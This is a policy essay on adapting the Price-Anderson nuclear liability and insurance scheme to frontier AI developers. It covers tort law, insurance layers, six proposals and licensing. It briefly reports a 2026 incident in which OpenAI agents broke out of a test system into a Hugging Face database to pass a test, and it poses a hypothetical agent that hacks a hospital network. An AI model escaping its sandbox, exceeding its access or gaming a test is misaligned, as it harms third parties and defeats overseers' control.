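# Nuclear-style liability for frontier AI: adapting the Price-Anderson Act

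## The nuclear liability system and the problem it would solve for AI

The Price-Anderson Act is the US law that determines who pays when a nuclear reactor harms people outside the plant. Congress passed it in 1957 and has amended and extended it several times since. Under the Act, the company that holds the reactor's license (the licensee) pays for the damage and must carry insurance to cover it. After a large enough accident, every other company with a large reactor must contribute too. The Act also limits their combined liability.

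Several scholars and think tanks want a regime like the one that pays for reactor accidents to cover AI catastrophes. It would apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case for it rests on a similarity the two industries may share, that a single company could cause losses many times larger than everything it owns. The industries differ in many other ways, including the reason for wanting such a law.

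### Why Congress acted in 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to hold and use nuclear fuel in quantity. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, their report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, that insurers could then offer only $60 million of cover. Few people expected a major accident, but one could have exhausted this cover and left the companies to pay the rest. Utilities and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business unless the law limited their liability. Francis McCune of General Electric was among the witnesses in 1957. Suppliers had particular reason to worry because they earned only the price of their equipment but might be liable for an entire disaster.

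Congress required licensees to carry the $60 million, promised $500 million of federal money on top, and barred claims beyond the resulting $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). The US Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), which describes the law's two purposes as protecting the public and encouraging the industry.

The first purpose carries over to AI easily, but the second has not so far, because AI developers have built and sold their models without the limit on liability that utilities needed before they would build reactors. The current administration is not keen to offer one either. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused AI companies a "liability shield" and told them to take responsibility for themselves. His objection would apply to a cap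 on liability, but not obviously to compulsory insurance, which developers would pay for in advance.

Congress has rebuilt the system several times, and the industry's money has largely replaced the government's. Arceneaux and colleagues give the main steps up to 2005:

- 1957: Congress passes the Act, with $60 million of private insurance, $500 million of federal money and a limit of $560 million.
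- 1975: Congress adds assessments on all large reactors, payable only after an accident and worth up to $5 million per reactor. It keeps the $560 million limit and pledges to review any accident that exceeds it.
- 1988: Congress raises the maximum assessment to $63 million per reactor, adds a possible 5% surcharge and gives federal courts jurisdiction over the lawsuits.
- 2005: Congress raises the maximum again, to $95.8 million, and extends the Act through 2025.
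- 2024: Congress extends the Act to December 31, 2065.

Congress last extended the Price-Anderson Act through a spending law, the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 (Public Law 118-47), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Some accounts wrongly credit the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law of the same year. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, because reactors that already have the Act's protection keep it for as long as they operate.

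The table sets out the present system for one accident at a large reactor, with the Congressional Research Service's figures for February 2025.

| Part | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer | Private insurers of the site where the accident happens | Up to $500 million |
| Secondary layer | Licensees of all 95 covered reactors, if losses exceed the primary layer | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, about $15.0 billion in all |
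| Surcharge | The same licensees | Up to 5% more, about $0.75 billion |
| Liability cap | The industry owes nothing more | About $16.3 billion in total |
| Congressional pledge | Congress would decide | No fixed sum |

About 97% of the industry's money is therefore a promise to pay later. Nobody has yet had to keep that promise, because no US accident has caused public damage above the primary layer. The last row is an even weaker commitment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, Congress is committed "to determine whether additional disaster relief is required", so it could decide that none is.

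People near a reactor depend on this arrangement because ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family whose house becomes uninhabitable after one cannot claim on its home insurance. Supporters of the Act value it because it assures compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. Critics call it a subsidy because the cap spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. Both can be right, since the Act secures about the first $16 billion of compensation but makes anything beyond that uncertain.

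### Fault, insurance and companies that cannot pay

Price-Anderson modifies tort law, which lets injured people recover money from whoever caused the injury. Victims usually sue for negligence, which requires proving that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the damage. Under strict liability, victims must prove causation and damage but not carelessness. Courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

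Which rule applies decides who bears the risk that remains after a company has been careful. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its model still causes a disaster, the victims bear the loss under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability. For AI this may be the usual situation. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by operating a computer.)

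Neither rule helps much when the defendant runs out of money. Suppose a hypothetical AI company is worth $10 billion and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. If a safety measure costing $300 million a year would remove the danger entirely, society would benefit because the measure prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, but the company's owners would lose money on it because it saves them only $100 million.

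Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it could owe. The threat of damages therefore deters it too little. If the disaster happens, the victims would collect at most ten cents on the dollar, and probably less, because much of a technology company's value consists of profits that investors expect it to earn, and the disaster would lower those expectations.

Liability insurance can restore the incentive. The insurer charges a premium and agrees to pay the damages the policyholder owes, up to a limit. Full cover in the example would cost about $1 billion a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer can verify the safety measure and drops the premium once the company adopts it, the company spends $300 million to save $1 billion. If the insurer cannot tell safe companies from dangerous ones, it must charge them all the same premium, and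 the incentive disappears.

The company would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $1 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. This is the basic argument for making insurance compulsory. An insurer willing to sell the policy would also be hard to find. The $500 million in the primary layer is the most that licensees can buy commercially for a nuclear site, and it equals 0.5 percent of the loss in the example. Even the full $16.3 billion would cover less than a sixth of that loss. Price-Anderson reduces the judgment-proof problem by putting a whole industry's money behind each reactor, but does not eliminate it.

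*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts policies for harm by AI agents into conventional tort liability, immunity in exchange for safety measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation. Price-Anderson combines elements of all three. Victims still bring claims for damages, but the Act caps what the industry owes, and victims of a sufficiently severe accident need not prove fault.

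### How a victim of an AI disaster would sue today

Congress has passed no general law on liability for AI harm. In August 2026, a selective tracker of federal AI legislation kept by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Victims of an AI disaster would therefore rely mostly on state tort law.

Suppose a freight company tells an AI agent to find out when a hospital can accept a delivery. The agent, which runs on a frontier developer's model, breaks into the hospital's network to get the answer and disables the network, and patients die. Their families have no contract with either company. They could sue both for negligence, but to win against the developer they would need to show what it did wrong in training or testing the model. That would be slow and expensive, though not impossible, since plaintiffs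 can demand internal documents once a case is under way. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, goes further and considers the burden impossible because a few companies hold the evidence. It has drafted a strict liability bill for catastrophic harm.

The families could also sue under product liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective design or a missing warning. This requires courts to treat an AI system as a product, which they have begun to do. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, cited in the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go forward. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so the case did not produce a verdict. Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users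 post, also seems unlikely to protect developers. It does not cover what a platform itself creates (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

Cases are arriving quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Many of the states' allegations echo their earlier claims against Meta, so these suits may reveal little about what a developer owes to a stranger whom its model harms. A pending Florida case bears more directly on that question. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

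Foreseeability will matter in most of these disputes, and AI developers are unusual in that their executives have warned the public about the dangers for years. VandeHei and Allen expect plaintiffs to use the warnings as proof that the companies knew, and the companies to reply that they spoke openly and worked to reduce the danger. The warnings would help the hospital families show that harm of this general kind was foreseeable, but not that a particular precaution was missing or that it would have kept the agent out of the hospital.

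Hacking law fits the case badly too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main federal statute requires proof of intent, and in the example no human intended a break-in. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says more broadly that an agent might do something that would count as a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He may be overstating the gap for civil suits, where negligence does not require intent. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law does not create strict liability, so a company can still argue that it was careful.

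### The developer's share and the user's

After a reactor accident, a victim can claim against the licensee. The hospital families would have to work out how to divide the blame between the developer and the freight company, and US law gives them little guidance. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents and says blame is hard to divide because the developer and the user both shape how a model behaves. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it remains unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

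In the best-known incident so far, in 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test system and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass a test. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so responsibility did not have to be divided between a developer and a user. Bessent called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Responsibility is harder to assign in the freight company's case. The company's instruction was perhaps careless, but the developer had trained a model that would break into a network to follow it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes of this kind, over agents that follow ambiguous instructions or exceed their authorization.

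A business that uses agents cannot count on the developer to take the blame. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the business had inadequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Such a contract does not normally bind the victims, who never signed it, but it can move the final bill from a rich company to a poor one, which recreates the judgment-proof problem.

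Bills before Congress or in draft would divide responsibility differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose amending the hacking statute so that both operators and developers of AI agents would face civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

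Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further in holding developers liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could sue under it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use, could be liable for misusing or modifying it without authorization, but could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent. A deployer could not get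 this dismissal if the developer were bankrupt, but that would help victims only if the deployer had money to compensate them.

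## What the AI proposals would copy

Six proposals published between 2024 and 2026 would adapt Price-Anderson to AI. All six address the same problem, that private insurers alone cannot cover the AI losses in question, but they would copy different parts of the nuclear system. Some would copy the rule that one company is liable for the whole accident. Others would copy the layers of funding, and most would add a firm government commitment, which Congress does not give the owners of large reactors today.

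### Everyday AI products or rare disasters

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), by Renee Henson of the University of Missouri School of Law, proposes covering the widest range of harm. The government-backed insurance would apply to AI products in general, which need not contain a frontier model. Examples include risk management tools in health care and autonomous vehicles.

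Henson's main concern is how to price the insurance. Insurers normally base premiums on how often a type of accident has happened and what each one cost. New AI products have little such history and can do harm in many ways, so insurers offer little cover. Henson compares them to early nuclear power, a promising technology with unpredictable dangers. The proposed program therefore has its own pricing model and government oversight, so that victims receive compensation while development continues. Any such model will involve guesswork at first. If premiums are too low, taxpayers subsidize AI companies, and if they are too high, they discourage products that may be safer than what they replace.

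In *'I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds'*, Henson (2024) pairs Price-Anderson-style insurance with strict liability, on the theory that AI, like blasting, is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, Henson (2026) argues for specialized liability insurance to protect internet businesses against claims over their algorithms. This later proposal is less like nuclear accident insurance and more like an ordinary business policy.

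Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) addresses much larger and rarer events. It covers only frontier models and what it calls Critical AI Occurrences (CAIOs), in which AI causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic loss. Henson's program would cover an autonomous car's collision with a cyclist, but the collision would not be a CAIO.

This difference affects how much of Price-Anderson is worth copying. Cars crash often enough to give insurers a claims record, so private insurers could take over from a government program for autonomous vehicles after some years. A single crash also costs too little to justify charging the whole industry for it. A catastrophe that has never happened has no claims record, and it could cost more than any one company or insurer owns. The elaborate parts of the nuclear system exist to cover losses of that size.

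### The developer as the only defendant

Trout would give frontier developers strict, exclusive and limited liability to third parties for a critical AI occurrence (CAIO). A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, and it would lose most defenses based on the victim's conduct. It could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

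Under exclusive liability, which lawyers call channeling, victims could sue only the developer. If an AI agent shut down hospitals across a country after a freight company gave it a careless instruction, the patients' families would have no claim against the freight company. US nuclear law is less strict because it also lets victims sue a reactor's suppliers, though the licensee's cover pays those claims.

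Trout assigns liability to the developer because it can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. Users can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous and as developers gain more knowledge than users of how the models work. This argument is weaker when the user removes safeguards or gives an agent a plainly reckless task. Exclusive liability also helps insurers. If five companies might all be liable for the same disaster, an insurer that covers all five could have to pay five times, so it limits the coverage it sells to each. If only one company can be liable, the insurer can offer all of that coverage in one policy.

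Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless, even though they would not pay for damage above it, because a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. A cap well above that limit, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company cover more damage than it does now. For the hypothetical $10 billion company described earlier, a fully insured cap of $50 billion would raise the amount available to victims at least fivefold, and the premium would reflect the larger sum. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would lead to more care. Developers would probably respond by building less, and Trout wants to keep premiums affordable because frontier AI may bring large benefits.

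The compulsory insurance is meant to do more than pay victims. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they spend least on avoiding it and move fastest. Their premiums would reflect insurers' estimates of the danger rather than their own. Requiring every developer to buy insurance also prevents a market in which only the riskiest want it. Because insurers would have to pool their capital to offer any cover, Trout thinks they would not compete by being lenient and could act partly as regulators, inspecting developers and funding safety research.

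Trout's liability paper leaves out Price-Anderson's assessments on other licensees, which supply nearly all of the Act's money. A cap of $200 billion would be 400 times the primary layer for a nuclear site. Insurers could not provide anything close to that, so without the assessments, either the cap would have to be far lower or someone else would have to pay. Trout suggests that developers might form a mutual, an insurer they own themselves. The paper assigns risks that no insurer can bear to a separate government program.

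Two years later, Trout and 36 co-authors returned to developer liability in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI insurance. The report is more tentative, describing strict liability for certain catastrophic harms as worth exploring. It says that exclusive liability would make the risk easier to insure. Under its definition, exclusivity limits only whom victims may sue, so a developer that had paid could generally still try to recover the money from a user or supplier. The report also raises the possibility that other developers would share any liability left over when the responsible one goes bankrupt.

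The proposals don't settle how to treat punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Barring them would make liability easier to insure. Gabriel Weil, a co-author, would instead expand them so that a developer pays for a catastrophe it nearly caused.

### Who pays above the insurance

Nicholas Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) looks most like Price-Anderson on paper. It proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance the government sells to insurers). It also draws on federal programs in agriculture, health care and finance, where government support kept private markets working despite unpredictable losses.

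The middle tier resembles Price-Anderson less closely. In the working version of *Reinsuring AI*, the industry pool absorbs "recurring, non-catastrophic losses" and federal reinsurance covers the rare, very large ones. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, reactor licensees pay into the shared secondary layer only after an accident too large for the primary layer. Taxpayers would therefore start paying under Stetler's plan at roughly the point where the nuclear industry has to. That may suit a young industry with few members, but it weakens one of the best arguments for the nuclear model, that companies pay for one another's disasters.

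In return, the government would gain influence over safety. Insurers would require good safety practice as a condition of cover, and the program's eligibility criteria could change as the technology changed. Stetler presents this as an alternative to "predictive licensing regimes", in which a regulator would have to judge a model's dangers before allowing it. Nuclear operators, by contrast, need both a license and insurance.

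AIUC's report is mostly about insuring businesses that use AI agents, and Trout and colleagues call its part on catastrophes preliminary. They think a disaster in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, but that the insurers could still pay. For losses above about $50 billion, most of the money would have to come from governments. They would add a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and perhaps catastrophe bonds, as a layer between ordinary insurers and the government.

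Catastrophe bonds raise money before an accident, whereas nuclear assessments rely on reactor licensees' promises to pay afterward. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If the specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. Securing the money in advance is expensive, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also know far less than the developers about what they were insuring.

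The top layer would be a government backstop, a promise to pay the losses that the private layers cannot. Trout and colleagues want the government to commit in advance because it would probably have to help after a disaster anyway, and a formal promise would let it require better security, more transparency and contributions from developers in return. The government might also give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, taken from classified tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or attack computer networks.

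The AI proposals cite Price-Anderson as the precedent and describe its third tier as the government's. That matches the 1957 law, but the current arrangement for large reactors includes no firm promise of federal money. The proposals also note that the nuclear system has earned the government a modest profit. That is weak evidence of what an AI backstop would cost, because no US reactor accident has yet exceeded the primary layer.

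### Allen's staged backstop

Gregory Allen argues for an AI backstop in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen is less concerned about a runaway model than about businesses that cannot get insurance. According to press reports he cites, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers are cautious partly because a defect in a widely used model could harm thousands of their customers at once. Such correlated losses undermine insurance, which normally relies on the many customers who have no accident to pay for the few who do.

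Allen would have private insurers and AI companies pay first, then an industry pool funded by assessments after the event, and the federal government last. The alternative is the terrorism insurance program Congress created in 2002 under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the government pays most of the losses above a threshold under that program. If total insured losses stay below limits set by law, it then recovers much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. Businesses such as bakeries and building firms could therefore end up helping to pay for an AI disaster, whereas Price-Anderson's assessments fall on companies in the industry that created the risk.

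Allen is not entirely consistent about this choice. Elsewhere in the paper, Allen recommends a "TRIA-style" backstop, but in the detailed recommendation Allen calls Price-Anderson the better template, partly because AIUC's report cites evidence that the terrorism insurance program has made policyholders less careful.

Allen also credits AIUC's report with figures for AI that it does not propose. Allen says it sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private money at the bottom and an industry pool "in the low tens of billions". In their discussion of backstops, Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the sizes of the two *nuclear* layers. They note that the proportions in their diagram of an AI version are illustrative, and they use "low tens of billions" for the size of catastrophe that private markets could still bear. Allen appears to have merged these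 statements into a proposal. The $13 billion nuclear figure is also out of date, since the secondary layer had reached about $15.0 billion by February 2025.

The most distinctive part of Allen's plan is its timing. The government would first build a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers could learn how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Meanwhile, federal and state officials would work out which losses businesses cannot insure. Congress would then use the database and the officials' findings to decide whether to create a backstop and how large to make it. Allen argues that legislating earlier would mean authorizing a backstop "in the dark".

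The law would also have to define the trigger before any disaster, specifying a type of model failure, an amount of loss and an official to certify that both conditions had been met. As a warning, Allen cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides settled only in January 2024.

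Allen concedes that the nuclear comparison has limits. The US has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and one federal agency supervises them. A faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of places, inside businesses with no common regulator. Allen therefore expects an AI version to need a different trigger and a new way of dividing the first losses between developers and the companies that use their models. The recommendation does not settle who would be liable.

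The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about uninsurable AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Allen answers that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a federal promise can change behavior before anyone collects on it, because insurers and developers who count on public money have less reason to prevent the largest losses. Allen criticizes the terrorism program for this same effect. Making the industry pay first reduces the problem, but only if its share is large.

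### An indemnity priced by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) offers the most original of the six plans. Under its AI Disaster Insurance Program, the government would indemnify developers against risks that no insurer can bear, meaning that it would promise to pay what they owed. Anyone training a model above a set amount of effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

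The government once sold indemnity to reactor operators in a similar way, but Trout considers the fees crude. Officials multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not reduce the fee by running the plant more safely. Trout wants the fee to reflect risk, with a government agency estimating how bad various disasters would be and regularly surveyed experts estimating how likely they are. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and experts gave a training run a 0.1% chance of causing it, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion.

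The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their models and have the most reason to understate the danger. To get honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

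Suppose the question is whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1%. Everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do. A "yes" earns an information score equal to the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ +0.41

A "no" was less common than predicted, at 70% instead of 80%, so it scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. This scoring rule favors honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the group does, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Telling the truth is then the best strategy if the respondent expects most others to tell the truth too.

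A developer facing a $1 billion fee might still lie. Trout suggests either making the rewards for honesty much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, developers could still agree among themselves to report low risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees, so they might exaggerate the risks instead. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would also fine anyone who colludes and reward whistleblowers.

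The scoring method compares experts' opinions with one another because there are no past disasters to check them against. If most experts share a mistake, the method will reward them for reporting it honestly. Trout's fee would also rise with compute, much as the nuclear fee rose with power output. It would improve on the nuclear fee only if the survey could distinguish a careful developer from a careless one using the same amount of compute.

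The government would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching formula called Quadratic Financing. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects that more developers supported. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no public money, but one that gets $1 million from each of four developers ends up with (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula favors research that helps the whole industry, but developers could abuse it by trading contributions to one another's projects, so it too needs rules against collusion.

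Trout also wants the program to have an expiry date or to shift responsibility to private companies over time, as Congress intended for Price-Anderson. An expiry date offers limited protection because Congress can extend it, as it has extended Price-Anderson's to 2065.

A government could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so for the very worst outcomes the fee would act as a tax on dangerous training rather than as insurance. Trout acknowledges the resemblance to a tax. The evidence for the two mechanisms is also thin, and Trout asks for more tests of both. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout argues for insurance over other market-based ways of governing AI because they would have to build from scratch the experienced companies and established regulation that insurance already has. That objection also applies to the indemnity plan.

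### The authors' interests

Some of the people making these proposals would benefit from them. AIUC insures customers for up to $50 million each if they first meet AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. Compulsory insurance would probably enlarge its market, and so would a federal backstop that made other insurers willing to take part.

Trout wrote the two 2024 papers with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and later became a research fellow at AIUC. In an article published after the move, Trout disclosed the job and said the research described there was done before it and received no AIUC money. AIUC's report has four authors from the company and others from the insurers QBE and Generali and the insurance broker Aon. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, companies whose liability such a regime might limit, also took part. The report lists 37 names, but according to a note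 in it, only Trout necessarily stands behind every claim.

AIUC's estimate in the report that poor insurance for AI could cost the US economy about $200 billion over a decade deserves particular caution. AIUC scaled the figure from an International Monetary Fund forecast without access to the Fund's full model, and the figure supports the case for AIUC's own product.

The nonprofit Fathom paid for Allen's paper, as Allen discloses. Allen recommends that governments license independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom developed the idea of these organizations, so its interest as sponsor bears more directly on that recommendation than on the backstop. Bri Treece of Fathom co-wrote AIUC's report.

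Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose their own verifiers and prefer lenient ones. Weil would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public license and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules limit some conflicts of interest but do not stop a developer from looking for the most lenient licensed verifier.

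The table compares each plan with Price-Anderson as it now applies to large reactors.

| Proposal | Keeps | Changes | Drops or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, developer liability | Compulsory insurance; a liability cap; no need to prove fault after a catastrophe | Victims may sue only the developer; near misses can count as catastrophes | Drops assessments on the rest of the industry |
| Trout, government indemnity | An expiry date | Revives federal indemnity, with fees based on experts' estimates of risk | Drops private insurers for the risks it covers |
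| Stetler | Compulsory private insurance; a shared industry layer | The industry pool pays recurring smaller losses; federal reinsurance pays for catastrophes | Drops approval based on predicted danger |
| Henson | Special insurance for a technology that insurers struggle to price | Covers AI products in general; adds a pricing model and government backing | Drops the focus on rare disasters |
| Trout and colleagues (AIUC) | Private insurance first, then industry money | Adds a mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government commitment | Leaves the size of each layer and the treatment of punitive damages open |
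| Allen (CSIS) | Private insurance first, then assessments on the industry | Adds a federal backstop, but only after officials collect loss data | Leaves the liable party and the size of each layer open |

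## Licensing as the condition for the rest

Most of these plans would put duties on a defined group of AI developers. Someone would have to decide which companies belong to the group and stop any that refuse to pay. The reactor license makes both possible in nuclear power. Stetler would do without a license for AI. Whether that could work depends on exactly what the nuclear license does.

### What the reactor license does

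The license identifies the company that has to pay, so victims do not have to work out who was in charge. The Atomic Energy Act, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to build, possess, transfer or use a reactor without a license. Section 2234 of the same title forbids any direct or indirect transfer of a license without the NRC's written consent, so a utility cannot quietly hand an aging plant to a shell company with no money.

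The licensee must then prove that it has insurance. Section 2210 (govinfo) makes financial protection a condition of every commercial reactor license, and Part 140 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR) gives the details. The licensee normally files a copy of its policy with a certificate from the insurers, and the NRC writes its approval into the license. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the licensee must report its renewal or file other proof of cover, so the NRC should learn of a lapse before it happens.

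The license also commits the company to pay for other companies' accidents. When it receives the license, and every year afterward, the company must show that it could pay the maximum assessment of $158,026,000 per reactor. It can do this with a bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities held in escrow, or a certified financial statement showing that it could find the cash within three months. The NRC's rules cap the charge for one accident at $24,714,000 per reactor in a calendar year. Collecting a full assessment would therefore take seven years, and a company's promise to pay over that period is worth little unless someone can enforce it.

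If a licensee does not pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and acquire a lien, a legal claim on all the company's property. If the NRC finds that the company can afford to repay the money but it has not done so within 120 days of receiving notice, the NRC moves to suspend its license for 30 days and can terminate the license after that. The NRC can also suspend or revoke the license of a company with inadequate insurance. Under section 2236, in the govinfo text, it can take back nuclear material after revoking a license and, in extreme cases, enter the plant and operate it.

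The NRC judges whether a reactor is safe before licensing it, but none of these steps requires that judgment. A government could issue a purely financial license, for which it would confirm only who the company was and that it could pay. Much of the argument over licensing AI concerns safety licenses, which are far harder to design.

### What US law requires of frontier developers

No US federal law requires a license to train, use or release a frontier model. Steptoe's August 2026 tracker listed no such statute, and the main Senate proposals stalled in the fall. These included John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators expected none of them to advance, although Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on theirs (Solender,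 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By September 29 it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

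One draft of a Senate AI bill came fairly close to licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement because, if the government is slow or short of staff, a developer can go ahead without waiting for approval.

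The government also has some influence through trade law. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls can limit who receives a model, but they do not require its developer to carry insurance.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it "morally binding" and reports that it requires four layers of controls and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized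 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported terms include no insurance or fund for victims, and a company that broke them would not lose its right to operate.

The accord could still matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary standards already have some legal force because US courts ask what a reasonable company would do, which may be more than most companies do. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A developer that ignored its own auditor would probably have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

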